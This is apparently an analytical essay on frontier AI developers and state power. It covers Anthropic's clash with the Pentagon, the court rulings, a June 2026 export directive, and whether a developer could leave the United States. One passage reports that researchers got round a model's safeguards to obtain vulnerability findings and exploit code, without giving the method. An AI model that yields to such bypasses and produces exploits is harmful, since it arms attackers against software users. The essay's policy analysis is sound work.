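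Users who dislike a developer's rules can switch to another developer, or download an openly available model and run it themselves. So although developers make rules on the scale of a state, they lack a state's authority to bind people. The evidence that they act as courts is weak. They hear appeals from users whose accounts they have suspended, but those users can still go to an ordinary court.

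### Who may use a dangerous model

Developers have recently begun to decide who can use a model that is very good at finding security flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which deployed its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. Anthropic in effect chose who could start repairing their software first. Governments make similar choices when they license the sale of explosives or weapons.

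The evidence for this security function is fairly good, but the company does not have final authority over it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government. In June an export directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

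### Agreements with foreign governments

OpenAI started its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025. Under the programme, the company offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, and expects partner countries to invest in Stargate, its wider data centre project. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner.

These agreements are weak evidence of a diplomatic function and have more in common with an arms manufacturer's export deals. They look a little like diplomacy because executives negotiate with ministers over something that affects national security. But OpenAI said that it would coordinate the programme with the US government, the Emirates needed American export licences for the chips, and no government treats OpenAI as a party to a treaty.

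### Government reliance on clouds and models

Governments depend on cloud computing. Amazon claimed in 2020 to host services for more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, according to Atal and colleagues. They also report that European attempts to build an alternative to the American clouds have so far failed. But of the three leading AI developers, only Google owns one of the largest clouds, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies.

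Governments' dependence on particular models is harder to judge. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026, the government's personnel office blocked it at once and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These agencies could evidently manage without it. The armed forces got six months to phase it out, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that they used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after relations with the company broke down. The evidence of dependence is therefore strong for clouds but only moderate for models, and most of it comes from defence.

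### What is missing

No frontier AI developer levies taxes. A subscription is not a tax, because a customer who stops paying loses only the service. No developer has soldiers, police or prisons. An army officer may use Claude to help choose a target, but still takes orders from the state's commanders. No state recognises a developer as a sovereign.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, comes closest to governing territory, through its influence over the city of Starbase. The city can levy a property tax only because Texas law allows it.

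### The power to switch a service off

Starlink in Ukraine is the usual example of infrastructural power, but accounts conflict about what Elon Musk did in 2022, partly because they concern two different incidents.

Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account.

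The other incident happened in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this was much more serious than the refusal over Crimea, because Ukrainian troops lost a service they were already using in battle.

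Musk made the decision in both incidents, and the American government had little leverage over him. In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Erin Lockwood quotes a Pentagon official who recalled that the department could not simply hold Musk "in breach of contract". In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave it a firmer legal position.

Microsoft's case was different because it began with an action by its home state. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but said that it had never suspended its services to the court. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's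 own staff carried out the disconnection. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German package.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had promised to protect European customers from this kind of American pressure. Taggart and Schindler doubt that the company could keep the promise, and Khan's case gives them some support.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that specialises in electronic surveillance, because Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian and its partners had reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft found evidence for parts of the report. But the unit had reportedly already moved the recordings, so Microsoft may have done little to stop the surveillance.

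### Anthropic and the Pentagon: the contested uses

Five months later, Anthropic clashed with the American military over a similar ban. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without a human decision.

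That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. The surveillance argument is harder for a government to accept, because it implies that a supplier may refuse something the law allows.

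The two sides also disagree about how much control Anthropic wanted. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before any sanctions, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

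In November 2026 Michael described the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That does not match the court record, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute, or RedState's report that Anthropic allowed weapons development. Michael may have meant earlier restrictions that the company had since offered to drop.

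On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump issued his order to federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

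### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic could not change Claude or shut it down once the military had installed it, and the government no longer seriously argued otherwise. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made an earlier injunction permanent but rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim.

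The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage the military's purchases of AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

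This second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how it works, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably worried that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

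The majority's interpretation of "manipulate" seems too broad, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show a threat to national security, but it could begin its case with conduct that is normal across the industry. Katsas was right, though, that a company can limit what a customer can do by training the limit into the model before delivery, without a remote switch.

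It is less clear whether Anthropic had done so here. Lin found that the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The military could also test each new model before using it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on past refusals, even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

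Both rulings remain in force. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own systems and contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. A contractor has to remove Claude only if a contracting officer gives specific written instructions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three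 cases are a small basis for a forecast. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

### Who should set the terms?

Under ordinary freedom of contract, a supplier can set terms for the use of its product. It doesn't have to sell to an army, and an army that dislikes its terms can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did. The developer may also know more than the buyer about how its model fails. Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

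The argument for the government rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that after the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a vital system while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

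Both sides can agree that Anthropic may turn down a contract and that the Pentagon may, as Lin said, choose another supplier. They disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Thayer's argument gives good reason to keep Claude out of a missile system, but little reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work.

The accountability argument is also weaker where elected legislators have not made a decision. "All lawful uses" would often have meant whatever officials thought existing law allowed, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. Congress could settle the matter with a statute. The supplier's argument depends on competition. If every capable developer imposed the same restrictions, the military would have no other supplier, and the companies' terms would bind it like a law, though nobody had voted for them.

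### Four relations between states and AI firms

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, criticise the view that states and AI companies are rivals for a fixed amount of power. They sort dealings between the two by who acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side, and give one main case for each combination.

| Relation | Main case |
|---|---|
| A company weakens a state | Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election |
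| A state weakens a company | The EU imposed audits, transparency duties and fines on technology companies |
| A company strengthens a state | The Chinese developer DeepSeek censored sensitive topics, and state surveillance systems used its technology |
| A state strengthens a company | The Trump administration removed AI rules and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres |

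The Meta case is the least convincing, because the Russian operatives did the damage and Meta mainly failed to stop them. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a company means to undermine a state. They also have no measure of how much power either side gains or loses. Their scheme leaves out later effects too. For example, a government that uses a company's surveillance tools may be stronger at first but come to depend on the company.

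Anthropic and the Pentagon went through all four relations in less than a year. The 2025 agreement strengthened Anthropic, and Claude strengthened the military. Anthropic's restrictions then limited what the military could do, and Anthropic lost government business because of the designation. The scheme is therefore more useful for describing particular decisions than for classifying a company as a state's ally or rival.

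### Aspiring sovereigns or instruments of the state?

Contributors to the forum by Atal and colleagues disagree about whether states or companies are in charge. Maha Rafi Atal argues that some technology billionaires want to be sovereigns with their own territory. She thinks they want to capture the state and use its authority for their own projects, rather than escape it. She points out that they gave nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and then encouraged his administration to acquire Greenland, where several of them have backed mining or settlement plans. Many founders also hold special shares that keep them in control of their companies, so they can pursue political aims even when doing so reduces profit.

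Taggart and Schindler think that the American government has more power over technology companies than they have over it, because rivalry with China has made the companies strategic assets that the government can direct. Some, such as OpenAI and Palantir, have responded by seeking defence work.

Lockwood's essay in the same forum has some of the best evidence for Atal's argument. In 2025, while Musk was helping to cut American foreign aid, the US ambassador to the Gambia pressed a minister there to license Starlink. The state was working for a businessman's company. But Musk left the government that May after falling out with Trump, so his influence depended on the president's favour.

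Taggart and Schindler's view fits frontier AI developers better, since Trump could end most of Anthropic's federal business in an afternoon. But calling such companies instruments goes too far, because Anthropic refused the government's terms, won one of its two cases, and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Atal's thesis is also partly about billionaires' ambition to control the state, which they can have even if they fail.

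### How far does the East India Company comparison hold?

Atal also compares these billionaires' ambitions to those of the early company-states. AI developers resemble the East India Company in some ways but differ greatly from it in others.

The comparison fails on delegated authority. The Company's royal charter gave it a monopoly and let it make war and punish offenders, whereas AI developers are ordinary companies with government contracts. The US government has let Anthropic make some decisions about access to Mythos but has not given it legal authority over anyone.

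AI developers differ even more clearly from the East India Company in how they get their money. The Company taxed about 10 million people in Bengal, who could not refuse to pay, while AI developers rely on customers and investors, who can take their money elsewhere.

The Company also had an army, while AI developers have no armed force. Their nearest equivalent is a model that can break into computer networks, which a developer could in principle use as a weapon. But the police could still arrest the developer's staff and search its offices.

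Distance once protected the Company, because a letter to India and its reply took ten months. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired after three days. The government still has a similar problem, because it can contact a developer instantly without understanding what the developer has built. At a hearing in July, government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot assess them like hardware. Outsiders can at least test a model, though, whereas directors in London had to rely on reports from the people they were supervising.

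The comparison is most useful for showing how companies depend on their home state. The Company needed the British navy, and it needed Parliament to protect its monopoly. American developers need chips, electricity, permission to export and courts that enforce their contracts. Governments have also needed the companies. Lord North let the Company keep its monopoly in 1773 because Britain relied on the Company for Indian wealth. In April 2026 White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, while government lawyers were defending the decision to call his company a security risk.

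## Could a frontier AI developer leave the United States?

A developer on bad terms with its home government might consider leaving the country. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Woodruff argued in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, that the president could block such a move with existing laws and probably would. Four months later, the government used one of those laws against Anthropic, although the company was not trying to leave.

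To free itself from American control, a frontier AI developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country. The most valuable intellectual property is the model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A company that moved its headquarters to Europe but kept renting American data centres would still be subject to American control, since the government could order the data centres to cut it off.

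Staff would be the easiest to move, because Americans can generally emigrate and take their savings with them. The government can still restrict some of the work they do abroad. In October 2022, for example, it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China.

### Chips

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. Woodruff correctly argues that a company exports its chips even if it sells nothing and only ships them to its own building abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, defines an export in *Export* as including "sending or taking" an item out of the country "in any manner".

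But US export rules can cover an item without requiring a licence to export it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. To stop a shipment of chips to Austria, for example, the government might first have to create a licence requirement.

The bureau could do that in a day by sending the company an "is informed" letter. As the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, such a letter imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes these letters as fairly common for chip sales to China. The government normally bases them on a particular danger, such as a link to weapons of mass destruction, so it would find one harder to justify for a move to an ally. But a court might be slow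 to intervene, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of agencies.

A company that left its chips behind and bought new ones abroad would face the same export rules. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan, but the EAR also cover some foreign products made with American technology or software. Woodruff expects the government to threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment if they supplied a company that had left.

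### Money

The second law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents mostly use for sanctions. It lets a president freeze assets and block transactions without asking Congress. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* requires that the president be responding to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and that a foreign country or national have an interest in the property.

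The second condition is easy to meet, since transferring the company's assets to a new Austrian parent would give a foreign company an interest in them. The first is harder, because the company would be American and would have decided to leave while in America. Woodruff thinks the threat could be that frontier AI would fall outside American control. This argument is the weakest part of the legal case, but it could well succeed, because courts have usually deferred to presidents about what counts as an emergency.

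In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited these powers by ruling that IEEPA did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Woodruff replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas the government would be prohibiting a departure outright. The Act's wording supports this reply, because it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transfers and exports but does not mention taxes.

The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so a company that moved $10 billion in violation of an order could owe $20 billion. Wilful violations are also crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Banks and shipping companies that helped would face the same penalties.

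### Model weights

Woodruff writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, but in February 2026 that was doubtful for model weights. The Biden administration had put the weights of some advanced models under export control in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adopted a policy of not enforcing it. A company that copied its weights to a server in Vienna might therefore have broken no rule then being enforced. But the Commerce Department could have restricted the weights by letter as soon as it learned of the plan, so Woodruff was right about what the government could do.

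The company might answer that IEEPA does not let the president block exports of "information or informational materials". Congress wrote this exception with films, books and news in mind, but it applies regardless of format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to stop Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Model weights are information in some sense, though they work more like a machine than a film. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would not help the company much, because the EAR rest on a different statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the EAR have no equivalent exception, only a narrower one for software already widely available. A developer could use that exception by publishing its weights, but then every competitor would have them too.

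The constitutional argument is that code is speech, so the government cannot require a licence to send it abroad. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted this argument for the source code of an encryption program. It then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the government loosened its rules before the court could rule again. The EAR still reflect a compromise from that period, exempting printed books of encryption code but not necessarily electronic copies. According to Tech Policy Press, the policy debates that followed the encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code.

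Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because no programmer writes them and nobody can read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open. If the company won, it could move its weights without permission, but it would still need permission to move its chips, and perhaps its money.

### Leaving in secret, or with empty hands

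A developer would struggle to leave without the government noticing. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan, and reporters follow these companies closely. Chip smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while Woodruff estimates that a frontier developer would have to move millions. Most of these chips are in large data centres, which officials can easily watch. The government also wants chips to report their location, and Nvidia has built technology to do this.

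A company could instead abandon its assets and start again abroad. Woodruff thinks it would lose its position unless it was already far ahead, because it would give up its model weights, American investors and most of its computing capacity. It would also lose its banks, since every major international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States.

Rough figures for computing capacity support this. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, writes that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing capacity and Europe only a small fraction. The research group Epoch AI similarly found in a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers that about 75% of their total performance was in the United States, with 15% in China. But the survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Woodruff found no good figures for where each developer's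 own computing takes place. Toma adds that American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud services, so a developer that moved there might still rent from Amazon or Microsoft.

Developers have also promised to pay for years of computing in advance. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. It would still owe more than $400 billion even if it moved its headquarters abroad.

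Researchers could leave without their company and found a new one. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind did this in 2023 when they started Mistral in Paris, and the American government did not object. Woodruff doubts that researchers' knowledge alone would be enough to compete. Anthropic's history suggests otherwise, since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and it now makes some of the best models. But its founders had access to American investors and cloud companies. Private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU, according to Toma, so a lack of money and chips would probably hinder emigrants more than losing their old company's model weights.

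### Gradual moves and foreign invitations

A company could avoid a confrontation by growing abroad instead of moving. If its computing capacity doubled every year, today's chips would make up a quarter of the total in two years, so the location of its new chips would matter much more than that of the old ones. American companies are already planning large data centres in the Gulf, and the US government supports the projects.

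A gradual departure seems the most realistic way for a developer to loosen its ties to the United States, because each step looks like ordinary business. It is also slow, and the government could refuse an export licence at any point. Woodruff expects a backlash even against a gradual departure and cites a Biden-era rule, since rescinded, that would have made companies keep at least half their computing capacity in the United States. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also continue to cover American chips after they leave the country. Putting the chips in orbit would not avoid the need for government permission, since an American launch requires it too.

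Moving a developer's legal seat abroad without moving its chips would be cheaper but would achieve less. American tax law still treats a company that makes such a move as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and the company does little business in the new country.

Toma reports that Austria urged the EU to explore ways of attracting Anthropic by offering legal stability. Austria reportedly wanted the company to have a stronger presence in Europe, which would not require it to give up its American headquarters. Toma objects that Europe could not protect Anthropic from American pressure, because the United States could still cut off a single essential supply, such as chips or cloud services.

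A company that moved completely would also need a host strong enough to resist American pressure. Canada is close and friendly but depends heavily on trade with the United States. The EU is larger, but a developer based there would have to accept a regulator that can search its offices and fine it. China could perhaps protect a company from the US government, but the company would then be exposed to pressure from the Chinese government.

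### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

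At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The order therefore applied to a customer in Berlin, a student on a visa in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers in San Francisco. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

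The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the bypass could turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If those tests were sound, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers.

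The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but his order covered every foreigner. A more basic problem was that a customer who types a question to Fable never receives the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review is unpersuaded by an argument the government might make, that foreign rivals can copy a model by collecting its answers, because the EAR do not treat the mere possibility of laborious copying as a release. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled.

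Anthropic complied even though it thought the government was wrong. After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day.

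By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, staff for joint work and computing power for testing. Lutnick said the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

The episode supports Woodruff's view that the government can act quickly and that a company will obey first and argue later. It also shows that an office abroad would offer little protection, since the letter covered foreigners "wherever located". Rozenshtein considers weights the part of an AI system that export law fits best, so the government would have an even better legal case against a company moving its weights abroad.

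But the directive did not test the whole argument, because the government did not restrict chips or freeze any money. Anthropic wanted to keep its American customers and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to settle that a company determined to leave would not have. The directive also gave developers a new reason to leave. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign staff would make it much harder for American companies to recruit the researchers they depend on, and some of those researchers could work elsewhere.

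### "Voluntary" testing

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could test frontier models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). The government cleared a wider release on 8 July.

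Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers now need the government's approval in practice, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, points out that nobody outside the process knows which models the framework covers. The conservative analyst Dean Ball had already called the order a disguised licensing system in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026) for the Foundation for American Innovation.

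The description seems fair. Emil Michael, who also helps lead a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. An ordinary licensing law would at least give a company published criteria and a way to appeal.

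Delay is an effective threat because developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up, as Ball argues (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period were six months, the 19 days without Fable would have used up about a tenth of it.

This system makes it more advantageous to be outside the United States, mainly for companies that are already abroad. The government's threat relies on export law, which covers every model in the United States and many that American companies make elsewhere. That threat would be much weaker against a foreign developer that trained its models abroad, although such a developer would probably still need American-designed chips.

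### Manus and China

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer), moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government later ordered the companies to undo the purchase, as Wang and Gewirtz note in an article comparing how China and the United States treat their AI companies.

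Manus was far easier to move than OpenAI or Anthropic would be. It was small and built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it did not have to move huge data centres or frontier weights. China let it leave and intervened only when an American company bought it. The case suggests that moving headquarters may not end a home state's claim over a company, especially if its founders still have family or business in the home country. It is weaker evidence about whether the United States could stop a developer from moving.

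China also restricts foreign travel by some AI researchers, according to Wang and Gewirtz. The American government would find that difficult to copy, and IEEPA excludes ordinary travel from the powers it gives the president. But this kind of control has also harmed China's technology industry. After Jack Ma, a co-founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticised Chinese regulators in 2020, the authorities cancelled the public offering of its affiliate Ant Group and then tightened control over most of the industry. Alibaba's shares have since lost about two-thirds of their value, and Chinese venture capital has collapsed.

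### Would the government want to stop a departure?

Legal powers to block a move matter only if a president uses them. Woodruff expects broad support for using them, because both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. Trump has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which seems inconsistent with protecting that lead. Woodruff answers that chip sales earn money for an American company and make other countries rely on American technology, while a departing developer would take its profits with it. The government can also stop the chip sales later, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

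This reply is good for a hostile or sudden departure, but less convincing for a company the president likes, or for a partial move to a friendly country that has promised to invest in the United States. The June directive, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, shows that this administration will act against a company it distrusts. Rozenshtein reports that the government apparently had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, so a favoured company might have been treated more gently.

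Woodruff points out that threatening to relocate gives a company no leverage if the government would block its departure. In Clark, Golder and Golder's exit game, a government's dependence on a citizen gives the citizen influence only if the citizen can leave. When the government can easily block the exit, the same dependence gives it a reason to use force instead of making concessions. OpenAI's talk of leaving California was different because a state cannot stop a company from moving to Texas. A frontier developer bargaining with the federal government has to rely on smaller threats, such as building its next data centre abroad or turning down government work.

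## Should companies be able to exit, and what can states do about it?

The US government could probably stop a frontier developer from leaving, but people disagree about whether it should. Supporters of exit see it as a check on bad government. Critics object that the people a company affects rarely have any say in whether it leaves.

### The case for letting companies leave

A company that cannot leave has to put up with a hostile government until a court or an election helps it. Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling that officials had punished it for criticising them. If the company could have credibly threatened to leave, those officials might have been more careful.

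After the export directive of June 2026, an opinion piece in CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, urged AI companies to move their legal domicile and operations to a country that would promise not to interfere in return for investment and a reasonable rate of tax. The piece called the directive revenge for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models as it liked.

In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout published the best-known argument for competition between governments. Voters have little reason to admit what a public service is worth to them, because each hopes that others will pay for it. Tiebout argued that they reveal it by moving. A family that wants good schools and accepts high taxes picks one suburb, while a retired couple with no need for the schools picks another with lower taxes. Later writers extended the idea to companies, arguing that a state that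 regulates badly loses employers to its neighbours and that states can learn from each other's experiments.

American states have experimented with AI rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 with rules elsewhere. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed and lighter ones became law. Most of the surviving ideas are the same everywhere: developers should write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. But legislators learned this without any developer having to move, so the evidence is a stronger argument for variety between states than for exit.

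Exit can also protect speech. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in mainland China and redirected users there to its Hong Kong site. Lobbying Beijing could not have freed it from having to censor. Mainland users gained much less than Google did, because China's own filters still blocked many results and a Chinese search engine took most of the market.

The CounterPunch piece makes a bolder claim about speech, that AI models are code, code is speech, and the government therefore has no right to control them. It relies on an encryption ruling that the appeals court later withdrew, and it treats model weights as if somebody had written them. Its practical advice also depends on a promise not to interfere, which the next government may not keep, as Próspera's investors found in Honduras.

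### Where competition between governments fails

To reach his result, Tiebout explicitly assumed that people could move freely, knew what every town offered and had many towns to choose from. He also assumed that they lived on dividends, so that jobs did not restrict where they lived. A token issuer comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a frontier developer does not.

He also assumed that nothing one town did would affect another, and this assumption matters more for AI. Suppose a state with 2% of the American population could attract a developer by dropping a safety rule. The state would gain $100 million, but the expected harm from cyberattacks would be $300 million, spread evenly across the population. The state's share of the harm would be only $6 million, so it would drop the rule and leave the rest of the country to bear $294 million. Competition would push every state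 towards the same bad decision, even if each one served its own residents well.

When companies can easily move their legal seat, states competing for them can quickly lower their standards. Tesla moved its legal seat from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. In May 2025 Texas let companies bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the stock from suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the restriction almost at once, so a shareholder needed more than $30 billion of stock to bring such a case. Delaware had already loosened its rules on conflicts of interest that March, to stop other companies from following Tesla.

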